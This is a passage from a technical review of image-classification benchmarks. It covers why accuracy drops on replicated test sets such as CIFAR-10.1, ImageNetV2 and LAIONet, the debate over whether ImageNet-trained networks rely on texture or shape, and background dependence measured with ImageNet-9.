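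That leaves the distribution gap, and on CIFAR-10 the researchers had trouble finding it. They considered several candidates:

- **Duplicates.** They judged about 800 of the original test pictures to be near-duplicates of training pictures. If a network with 93% accuracy gets all of these right, its accuracy on the rest is (93 − 8) / 0.92 = 92.4%, so duplicates explain 0.6 points of a drop of more than eight.
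- **Settings tuned to the old pictures.** Retuning a VGG network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8% at best.
- **Class balance.** The new set has slightly too few ships. A balanced version raised the weaker models' scores by about 0.3 points.
- **A visible difference in style.** They trained networks to tell old test pictures from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
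- **Unfamiliar content.** Adding half of the new pictures to the training set barely improved accuracy on the other half, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another.

The last two results could simply reflect the small number of pictures involved. The networks that compared old pictures with new ones had only 3,200 examples to learn from, and only about 1,000 extra pictures were added to the 50,000 old training pictures.

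People did not find the new pictures harder. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that models most often got wrong, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new one, without knowing which set each came from. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. But the study was small and covered only about the hardest twentieth of each set, so the new set could still contain more moderately difficult pictures.

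### The effect of agreement among workers

The problem was easier to study with ImageNet, because every candidate image had a selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets of 10,000 images each from the same pool of candidates, changing only the selection rule. They reviewed all three by hand for wrong labels. The name ImageNetV2 usually refers to the first of the three.

| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change from original accuracy |
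|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the old validation pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Accept any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice between these rules changes the scores by 14 points, about as much as they vary among all the convolutional networks more recent than AlexNet, which took several years to develop. Anyone who had published only the third set would have concluded that ImageNet models lose no accuracy on new pictures.

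The models score much higher on the old validation set than on the matched set, even though the same workers gave the old pictures an average selection frequency of 0.71, which should make that set the hardest of the four. If scores rise in a straight line between the last two rows of the table, a new set would need an average frequency of about 0.9 to reproduce the original scores. Either the old and new pictures differ in some way that selection frequency does not capture, or the matching went wrong.

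### Why the match was biased

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching introduced a systematic error because it relied on rough estimates. Ten workers are too few to measure precisely how often workers in general would accept a picture.

They compare it to matching two piles of coins. The coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads every time, which happens to about one in 1,024. The fair coins they kept match the trick coins on the recorded flips, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

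The Flickr candidates resemble the fair coins, since most search results are unsuitable and few workers would accept them. When one of them gets a high score, there is a good chance that the score is due to luck. ImageNet's pictures had already been filtered years earlier, so their high scores are more likely to be accurate. If a researcher pairs a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture with the same score, the Flickr picture will on average have the lower true frequency.

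To show the size of the effect, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true frequencies with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average of such a curve is α / (α + β). They give the Flickr candidates the curve Beta(α, β) and ImageNet's pictures Beta(α + 1, β), which lies slightly higher. If n workers judge each picture, the matched set ends up with this mixture:

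n / (n + α + β) × ImageNet's curve + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr's curve

If α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 0.5 for Flickr and 0.6 for ImageNet. When seven out of ten workers accept a picture, the best estimate of its true frequency is 9/14, or 64%, if it comes from Flickr, and 10/15, or 67%, if it comes from ImageNet. Over the whole matched set, the weights are 10/14 for ImageNet's curve and 4/14 for Flickr's, as if the researchers had drawn four of every 14 pictures from the candidates without filtering. The average true frequency is therefore 0.57 instead of 0.6.

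With 40 workers, Flickr's weight falls from 29% to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero. These curves are only illustrative, and the real ones have a more complicated shape.

The bias also doesn't show up in the original figures, because the same votes were used to choose the pictures and to calculate the average of 0.73. This reuse makes the match look good, so detecting the error requires new votes.

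### Fresh votes

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per picture, with ImageNet and ImageNetV2 pictures mixed in the same grids. Workers accepted the ImageNet pictures 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 pictures 80.7% of the time, although the ImageNetV2 pictures had been two points ahead in the original votes.

Both figures are much higher than the original 71% and 73%, probably because the second group ran its survey differently. It paid workers about twice as much, admitted only those whose past work had a 95% approval rate, and included more good pictures in each grid. Since workers could not tell which pictures were old, these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

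A critic could still object that the new votes measure something slightly different from the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues answered this with three tests on the original votes alone:

1. They repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from about 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise in the votes was to blame.
2. They matched on five workers' votes and measured the result with the remaining votes. The first group of votes overstated the true selection frequency by two to three points.
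3. They used some of the votes to remove the worst candidates, then matched as before using other votes. The average frequency on the votes used for matching barely changed, but accuracy rose by about three points. If the match had worked, the starting pool should have made little difference.

These tests make it hard to doubt that the bias exists. Estimating how much accuracy it cost is more difficult.

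### How much of the gap remains

The basic method is to reweight ImageNetV2. One calculates a network's accuracy separately for pictures with each selection frequency, then averages the results using ImageNet's mix of frequencies:

adjusted accuracy = sum over frequencies of (accuracy on ImageNetV2 pictures with that frequency × share of ImageNet pictures with that frequency)

But this also relies on noisy votes, so it has a smaller version of the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, the jackknife, measures how much the estimate changes when each worker is left out in turn, then extrapolates to an unlimited number of workers. The second fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and to the network's accuracy at each frequency, allowing for chance in the votes.

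| Method | Gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new votes | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last estimate, a difference in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, but that figure depends on the curves fitting well. It is safer to say that the failed match accounts for at least half of the gap, since even the crudest method, which should underestimate the effect, removes 6 points.

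Even 3.6 may be too high. Some workers accept far more pictures than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Two groups of workers, whose standards may differ, also screened ImageNet's pictures, one around 2010 and one recently, while only the recent group screened ImageNetV2's. On the other hand, a real shift in the pictures or some overfitting could explain part of the remaining gap, and we cannot separate these causes with the data.

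The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. For the networks in this second study, the slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the better networks no longer gain more on the new pictures than on the old ones. The new scores still show no sign of levelling off, so large and growing overfitting remains unlikely.

Recht and colleagues took the drop as a sign that ImageNet models are fragile, because they fail on pictures only slightly harder than those in ImageNet. The correction shows that ImageNetV2 is a less faithful copy than it seemed, but it does not make the models better at the harder pictures. Both groups agree that accuracy depends strongly on how readily workers accept a picture, but neither can say what makes some pictures harder. Recht and colleagues suggest that small objects, unusual poses or photo filters may be responsible. Reweighting by frequency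 adjusts for all of these at once without identifying any.

The correction also doesn't apply to CIFAR-10.1, because nobody matched selection frequencies for it. These studies still have no accepted explanation for its 3 to 15 point drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues guess that a small difference in human judgement caused it, which is plausible because one person chose nearly all the candidates.

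### LAIONet: choosing pictures by their captions

In both of these collections, people looked at each picture before accepting it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) asked what ImageNet would look like without this step. They selected pictures from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures and accompanying texts from web pages, using only the texts.

A picture could enter a class only if its caption contained one of the class's names in WordNet, which was true of 21 million pictures. The caption also had to be close in meaning to the class's name and definition, because a name can have more than one meaning. "Puma" is another name for the cougar, but on the web it usually means a brand of sportswear.

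To measure closeness of meaning, Shirali and Hardt used CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that turns a text or a picture into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. It equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers required at least 0.82, about the highest value that still left pictures in most classes. They then dropped pictures that fitted several classes, those marked as unsafe, and those in which the class name appeared as written text. This left 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 classes, a set they call LAIONet.

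Networks trained on ImageNet lose 5 to 12 points of accuracy on LAIONet, and most of the highly accurate ones lose at least 10. These figures count every class equally. Weighting classes by their number of pictures in LAIONet lowers accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points, partly because the networks do worse on common objects. The loss does not depend much on the details of the selection. It was 10 to 15 points when a different language model compared the captions with the definitions, and 7 to 10 for accurate networks when Shirali and Hardt kept only the 50 best-matching captions per class.

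### How alike the pictures in a class are

Shirali and Hardt think the networks are less accurate on LAIONet because its classes are more varied than ImageNet's. They measured variety by calculating the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of pairs of pictures from the same class. If most pairs have a high similarity, the pictures in that class are much alike.

In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less similar to one another than ImageNet's. The networks tended to do worst in the classes where this difference was greatest. ImageNet's pillows, for example, are mostly rectangular, and networks trained on ImageNet have trouble with pillows of other shapes. They also miss thimbles lying among many other objects and boletes (a kind of mushroom) in a frying pan instead of a forest.

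The explanation they propose concerns what the person or program choosing a picture can see. A caption such as "pillow for sale" says little about the pillow's shape. A rule that looks only at captions therefore cannot favour rectangular pillows, except to the extent that people describe them differently. In terms of probability, once the caption is known, learning that the picture was selected reveals nothing more about it:

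probability of the picture, given its caption and that it was selected = probability of the picture, given its caption

This equality fails when people select pictures by looking at them. Suppose that 80 of 100 pictures captioned "pillow" show rectangular pillows and 20 show other shapes (the figures are invented). Selecting by caption keeps these proportions. If workers looking at the pictures accept 90% of the rectangular pillows but only 45% of the others, 72 rectangular and 9 other pillows remain, and the rectangular share rises from 80% to 89%. Every remaining picture is correctly labelled, but the class has moved towards the stereotype. A network trained on these pictures gets fewer examples of unusual pillows, and failing to recognise them hardly lowers its score on a test set made in the same way.

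### Testing the explanation

If inspecting the pictures makes a class more uniform, stricter inspection should make it more uniform still. The three versions of ImageNetV2 provide a test because they come from the same pool but differ in how much workers had to agree on a picture for it to be included. The pictures within a class become more alike as selection frequency rises. The version with the lowest selection frequency is about as varied as LAIONet, and the one with the highest is closer to ImageNet.

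This is the strongest of the three tests, because it changes one step of curation and keeps the source the same. Shirali and Hardt point out that it depends only on what happens as the frequency rises, not on any exact frequency, so the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found does not undermine it. The two results also support each other, because the lowest-frequency version was supposed to match ImageNet, and its greater variety is another sign that it did not.

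For their second test, Shirali and Hardt used ImageNet-Captions, which recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's training pictures. If pictures had been selected for ImageNet by their text alone, each picture's text should fit its class. Most do, but a sizeable minority fit poorly. For these, at least 5% of the other concepts fitted the text better on average, so something besides the text must have played a part. This could have been the workers' judgement, but search engines may also have analysed the pictures themselves, as Shirali and Hardt acknowledge, or used unrecovered words from the surrounding web page.

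In the third test, the researchers matched each recovered Flickr text to the LAION picture with the closest text. If text alone had determined which pictures were selected, the two sets should have been about equally varied. The LAION pictures were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes. But many of the Flickr texts have no close match in LAION-400M, so the paired texts were often only roughly the same. When the researchers required closer matches, the difference shrank but did not disappear over the range they could test.

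This last comparison also changes the source of the images. Flickr holds mostly people's own photographs, while LAION covers the whole web, including product pictures and illustrations. ImageNet's workers had instructions to reject drawings and paintings, but LAIONet had no such rule. Several of the classes where networks do worst on LAIONet contain such pictures, including painted Egyptian cats, cartoon hens and graphic images of torches. Rejecting a drawing requires looking at the picture, so it fits the causal argument, but it follows a deliberate rule about the medium and has little to do with a preference for typical examples of a class.

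LAIONet's selection also depends more on the images than the argument allows. Shirali and Hardt selected images by their captions, but they drew them from LAION-400M, which had already been filtered with CLIP to remove pairs whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3. This filter probably removed some unusual images along with the irrelevant ones. If so, a selection based purely on captions would be more varied than LAIONet but also contain more mistakes.

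The most serious difficulty is that nobody checked LAIONet's labels for mistakes. A picture that does not show its class makes the class look more varied and also lowers the networks' accuracy, so wrong labels could produce the same pattern as correctly labelled pictures of unusual pillows. Shirali and Hardt's main defence is that CLIP, choosing among the class names, is only two points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. They concede that CLIP may have an advantage on pictures that it helped to select. Some errors are easy to find. ImageNet's class "brass" means an engraved memorial plate and its "grille" is a car part, but many of LAIONet's "brass" pictures show other things made of the metal, and its "grille" pictures include other kinds of grille. Shirali and Hardt say that such classes are too few to matter much.

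They advise anyone who wants a varied dataset to choose pictures by a short description instead of by looking at them. Some wrong labels may be acceptable in a training set, but in a test set each one counts against a model that gives the right answer, so somebody has to look at the pictures to find the wrong labels.

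## Texture or shape: what ImageNet-trained networks use

New test sets measure how much accuracy a network loses when the selection of pictures changes, but not which features it uses. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a network could use either to classify it correctly. Researchers have tried to separate shape from texture by making pictures in which the two indicate different classes, and by removing one at a time. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions about ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

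### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on silhouettes and outlines of objects. The networks did much worse than people, but this may have been only because silhouettes look very different from the photographs the networks had trained on.

The researchers therefore made pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects. They used style transfer, which keeps the contours of one picture and repaints it with the colours and small patterns of another. One result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The four networks in the study could correctly classify all of the source images, which were 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures.

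Ten people each saw 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures briefly and chose one of 16 everyday categories. Their instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The measure is called shape bias:

shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks therefore chose the texture's category more often than the shape's. The measure excludes answers that matched neither, which were common because a substantial share of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

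### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues then created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The object's outline mostly survives, but its texture no longer helps predict the class. Training ResNet-50 on this dataset raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

ResNet-50's design had not changed, so the design does not force the network to rely on texture over shape. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Design still seems to matter somewhat, since AlexNet and VGG-16 differ by more than 25 points after training on the same photographs.

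The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of the stylized pictures. The network trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary ones on the same measure, which the researchers take as evidence that shape features transfer well. But they started this network from weights trained on ImageNet, so some of that accuracy may come from the earlier training.

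### Classifying from small patches

If texture is enough to classify most of ImageNet, ordinary training gives a network little reason to learn about whole objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNets, a version of ResNet-50 that sees only small patches. They replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, so that no unit receives information from an area wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network scores each patch for every class and averages the results:

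score for "cat" = (sum of the patches' scores for "cat") / (number of patches)

A BagNet averages the evidence from patches of an image, regardless of where the patches are. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture, a BagNet had the right class among its first five choices 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches it scored 80.5%, about as well as AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues later trained BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet and got much lower scores. Their figures, again for the first five choices, are:

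| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Networks can therefore largely solve ImageNet without global shape. But this doesn't show that ordinary networks ignore it, just as the success of CIFAR-10 networks on scattered pixels didn't show that ordinary networks rely on those pixels. Brendel and Bethge found some similarities in VGG-16. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled pictures in a way that kept their local patterns. Covering one part of a picture also barely changed how much VGG-16 relied on other parts more than 30 pixels away. However, deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, and the scrambling method doesn't work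 for ResNets.

The patches contain small shapes as well as texture. BagNets often use fingers against a greenish background as a shortcut for recognising a tench, a large fish, because ImageNet's tench pictures typically show somebody holding up the catch.

### The effect of the training recipe

The standard recipe for training on ImageNet cuts a random piece from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece of a cat's side shows fur but not the cat's outline, and it keeps the label "cat". Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) suspected in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that this cropping teaches networks to rely on texture.

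"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" compared four networks trained on random crops with the same networks trained on centre crops. Shape bias was higher with centre crops for all four. ResNet-50's rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Random cropping is therefore part of the explanation for texture bias, but ResNet-50 still preferred texture without it.

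Next, they distorted the colours of half the training pictures and added blur and noise. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
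| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions used more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The photographs were the same in every row, so changing the training recipe alone can turn a network that relies mainly on texture into one that relies mainly on shape. The first two steps did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, but the last three reduced it by almost five percentage points. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over all five steps.

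Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of copies of a smaller letter, with either the large or the small letter as the label. Both networks learned to identify the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. Networks trained on ImageNet retain information about shape that they do not use. A simple classifier applied to ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 80.9%.

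Another possible cause of texture bias is ImageNet's class list, since its 120 dog breeds have similar outlines and often differ in their coats. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks that need no class labels, then training only the final layers on ImageNet's labels. Learning to tell how far a picture had been rotated raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%, but learning to match altered copies of the same picture lowered it to 14.4%. The breed labels therefore cannot fully explain texture bias.

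### Three criticisms of the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict pictures favour texture for networks and shape for people. They make three criticisms:

1. **The textures contain other features.** Style transfer also carries over colours and small shapes. A "chair texture" can include recognisable parts of chairs.
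2. **The texture covers the whole picture.** It fills the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from every position gets more evidence for the texture's class.
3. **People answered by clicking on icons.** The icons showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have encouraged people to match shapes when they were unsure.

The third criticism could explain part of the 95.9% result for people, but not the networks' results, since the networks didn't use the icons. The second is more serious for the networks' results. If an elephant's skin covers the whole picture while a cat's outline takes up a narrow band, a network's choice of "elephant" may be weak evidence of how it classifies an ordinary cat.

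Burgert and colleagues also object to forced-choice tests, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting features and still depend on the other in normal photographs. They propose suppressing one feature and measuring how much accuracy falls.

### Removing one feature at a time

For this test, they chose 50 pictures from each of the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

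- To suppress global shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from written category names instead of icons, and could answer "not clear". The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

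| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
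| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy when texture is removed from the pictures, but only 28% when local shape is removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. A modern recipe that trains the same network design for longer, with more varied alterations to the pictures, raises the 28% to 62%. ViT, a vision transformer, does about as well as the retrained ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, comes closest to people. EfficientNet had extra training on about 300 million pictures and still lost three-quarters of its accuracy without local shape, so more data does not always help.

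### How far the suppression test can be trusted

Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These pictures probably have several features that indicate the same class, so losing one reduces accuracy less than it would in a typical picture. The selection also favors ResNet-50. With standard training, it scored 95.4% on the original pictures, higher than any other model in the table, although all the other models trained for ImageNet classification beat it on ImageNet as a whole.

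Burgert and colleagues also ran the test across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Average relative accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape, and local shape mattered more in 88% of the classes. Local shape is still more important than texture overall, but texture matters more than the 80% figure suggests. Part of the difference arises because 1,000 narrow classes are harder to distinguish than 16 broad ones.

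The alterations also differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the original texture, while shuffling a six-by-six grid leaves about 18% of the original shape. These measures are not on a common scale, but the comparison is still uneven. A network could lose little accuracy "without texture" simply because much of the texture remains.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from an eight-by-eight grid onto unshuffled pictures. The standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with shuffled tiles. About half of its loss could therefore come from the lines, although they break up some of the object's contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines alone and 35% with shuffled tiles. Some of the modern networks' advantage may come from a tolerance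 for sharp rectangular edges, especially as several of them were trained on pictures with rectangles pasted in from other pictures.

The scoring is also stricter for networks than for people, because a network's answer counted only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues used each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36% without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 scored 75%, almost the same as people. The order of the features remained the same.

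Finally, their standard ResNet-50 was trained on crops covering at least 30% of each picture, rather than the usual minimum of 8%. Hermann and colleagues had found that networks trained on larger crops rely less on texture, so this network may have relied on it less than the one Geirhos and colleagues tested.

### Two meanings of "texture"

Part of the disagreement is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues call a region a texture if its statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes, so many bottles side by side count as a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues restrict texture to repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. If a network labels a picture full of small bottles "bottle", Geirhos and colleagues would say it used texture, while Burgert and colleagues could say it used local shape.

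On either definition, ResNet-50 often classifies objects correctly without their overall outline. It keeps 83% of its accuracy when an image is cut into nine large tiles and shuffled, and BagNets do well without using the arrangement of patches at all. But people keep 96.5% of theirs in the same test, so doing well on it does not mean ignoring outlines. When several features indicate the same class, a person can lose one and still use the others.

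ResNet-50 still does fairly well when the tiles of a three-by-three grid are shuffled, but not when the grid is six-by-six. In a picture 224 pixels wide, those tiles are about 75 and 37 pixels wide, so ResNet-50 seems to depend partly on structures that fit into a third of the picture's width but not a sixth. This counts against the claim that it uses mostly texture, because shuffling tiles of fur leaves most of the fur intact. It also suggests that ResNet-50 works differently from a BagNet, which does fairly well with patches smaller than the tiles. Both conclusions are less certain because shuffling also adds lines where the tiles meet.

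### Medical and satellite pictures

If the training images determine which features a network uses, the same architecture should use different features in other fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets and repeated the suppression test. Removing colour substantially hurt performance on most of the medical datasets, except for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Removing texture hurt performance most on some tissue and blood-cell images and hardly affected it on images of skin or retinas.

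On all five satellite datasets, accuracy fell substantially without texture, and colour mattered too. Shuffling tiles reduced accuracy less than it did on everyday photographs. Many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are patterns without a typical outline, so texture is a sensible feature to use there rather than a shortcut. A field still looks like a field after its tiles are shuffled, so shuffling may remove less useful information from a satellite picture than from a picture of a dog.

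Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite models rely less on texture and colour and more on shape. Their performance fell by up to 20% less when texture or colour was suppressed, and by up to 7% more when shape was suppressed.

The medical results vary a lot between datasets, and some of the networks were weak. The retinal network, for example, classified only about 58% of unaltered images correctly. But the differences between fields fit the argument that training data shapes what a network learns, since the network design stayed the same.

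### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks that rely on shape are more robust, because noise, snow and rain disturb surfaces more than outlines. Training on both ordinary and stylized pictures reduced ResNet-50's combined error score on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged pictures, from 76.7 to 69.3. But stylizing also makes the training pictures more varied, which could improve robustness by itself.

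In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. They measured each model's shape bias with the cue-conflict pictures. They also measured its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-style pictures, damaged or unusually difficult ones, sketches and other artistic versions, and pictures altered by adversarial attacks.

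Models with a higher shape bias did worse on ordinary pictures, with no significant outliers. Among models without adversarial training, higher shape bias was associated with better results only on sketches and artistic versions, which lack the usual textures. Among adversarially trained models, accuracy rose and then fell as shape bias increased. The best of these models on sketches and under adversarial attack had a shape bias of about 50%. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias alone cannot predict how well a model generalises. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a training method increased shape bias without improving accuracy on damaged pictures.

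They had similar difficulty with other differences between networks and people. For instance, models that could use very fine detail, which people can hardly see, tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks. So it was sometimes a disadvantage for a model to see more like a person.

The study is correlational, and its adversarially trained models differed almost only in the attacks used in training. Its main result also seems to contradict one from Hermann and colleagues, who compared 16 network designs trained with the same settings and found that those with a higher shape bias were more accurate on ImageNet. Both results can be true. A better design may extract more information about shape, while a training recipe that makes one design rely less on texture reduces its use of a feature that helps on ImageNet.

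### A new test in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, blame the contradiction partly on the shape-bias formula. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

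Researchers have also questioned the cue-conflict pictures themselves. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 classes, their first choice matched the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

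Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture in separate pictures. It has 6,000 images, half from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half from ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, the researchers find the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking and take the reciprocal, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. They average these scores separately for shape and texture:

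texture preference = texture score / (texture score + shape score)

Kim and colleagues find that ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. They also find that networks with a stronger shape preference tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, whether the networks differ in training or in design. Networks that recognise both shapes and textures well also tend to be more accurate.

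The 0.49 is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' view that ResNet-50 has no strong preference for texture, but it is weaker support than it appears. Kim and colleagues chose classes and pictures so that networks would recognise both kinds of feature clearly, which makes a value near 0.5 more likely. Their test also never presents conflicting shape and texture in the same picture. A network could recognise hourglasses and strawberries equally well on their own and still classify an hourglass with a strawberry's surface as a strawberry.

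They defend the new test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected. On the new test, training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raise shape preference, and adversarial training does not change it significantly. On the cue-conflict pictures, adversarial training raises shape preference sharply. They consider this implausible because adversarial training is meant to make networks resist tiny changes to a picture. But a training method can have unintended effects. Those tiny changes often alter fine detail, so a network trained to resist them might well rely less on texture.

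## Backgrounds, viewpoints and framing: ImageNet-9 and ObjectNet

A network can also use features outside the object. Photographs of birds usually show a branch or some sky, and photographers usually put the bird near the middle of the frame. Researchers have measured how much networks depend on these patterns, some by editing ImageNet photographs and others by having people take new ones under fixed instructions.

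### Objects on other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, merged 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept only pictures in which ImageNet's makers had drawn a box around a single object, which left 5,045 training and 450 test pictures per class. From this dataset, ImageNet-9, they made several altered versions:

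- **Background only.** They covered the object's box with a strip copied from elsewhere in the picture.
- **Same-class background.** They cut the object out along its outline and pasted it onto the background of another picture from its own class.
- **Random background.** They pasted it onto the background of a picture from any class.
- **Next-class background.** They gave all objects of one class backgrounds from the same wrong class.

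Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed classified 40% to 50% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class. Some of that information may come from the size of the box covering the object, because a fish and a bus fill different shares of a picture. Even a network trained only on cut-out objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

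This doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses the background when the object is also there. To test that, Xiao and colleagues compared two kinds of network on the altered pictures. One was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other on the nine broad classes, using all of ImageNet's pictures of them. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Test pictures | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
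|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Loss from the change of background class | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

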